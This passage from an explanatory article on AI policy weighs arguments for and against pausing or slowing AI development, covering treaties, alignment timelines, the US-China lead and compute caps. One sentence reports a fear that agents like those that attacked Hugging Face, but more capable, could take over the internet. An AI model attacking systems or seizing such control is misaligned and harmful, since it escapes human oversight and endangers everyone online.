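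A treaty could also be dangerous if it collapsed, because both sides could suddenly put large numbers of idle chips back into research. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter this, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Governments would also have to agree on the inspectors and accept that inspections might reveal secrets.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

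In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. If he no longer believed that, he writes, Anthropic would stop. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Leicht considers a pause a blunder because a country that paused might have to restart from a worse position.

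Much of this depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei argued in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. The United States might be able to gain that much time on its own. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years, and if he is right, no American lead is long enough and only an international agreement could provide the time.

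The effect of a US pause also depends on how much China's progress relies on America's. The AI Futures Project estimated the US lead at four to eight months but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. Slowing down could lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to stop theft. If China can advance as quickly without American help, the lead would disappear sooner during a pause. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying, but China might be less willing to negotiate with a country trying to hold it back.

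People who see no need to slow down can doubt that AI will soon improve itself very quickly. The AI Futures Project's own forecasters gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of software engineering, and in July they also disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

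Whether rules would entrench today's leaders depends partly on how the rules are designed. If companies could use only 15% of their chips to make their models more capable, a company with a million chips could use 150,000, while a challenger with 200,000 could use only 30,000. Without the cap, the challenger could try to catch up by putting nearly all its chips into research. California's bill would exempt challengers that spend less than $1 billion a year, but not those close enough to threaten the leaders.

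Verified reports on how companies use their chips could settle some of this disagreement before anyone agreed on a pace for AI development. The reports would show how much computing power each company was using for capability research and whether smaller rivals were catching up that way. But Amodei and Lifland differ most on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, which the reports could not show.
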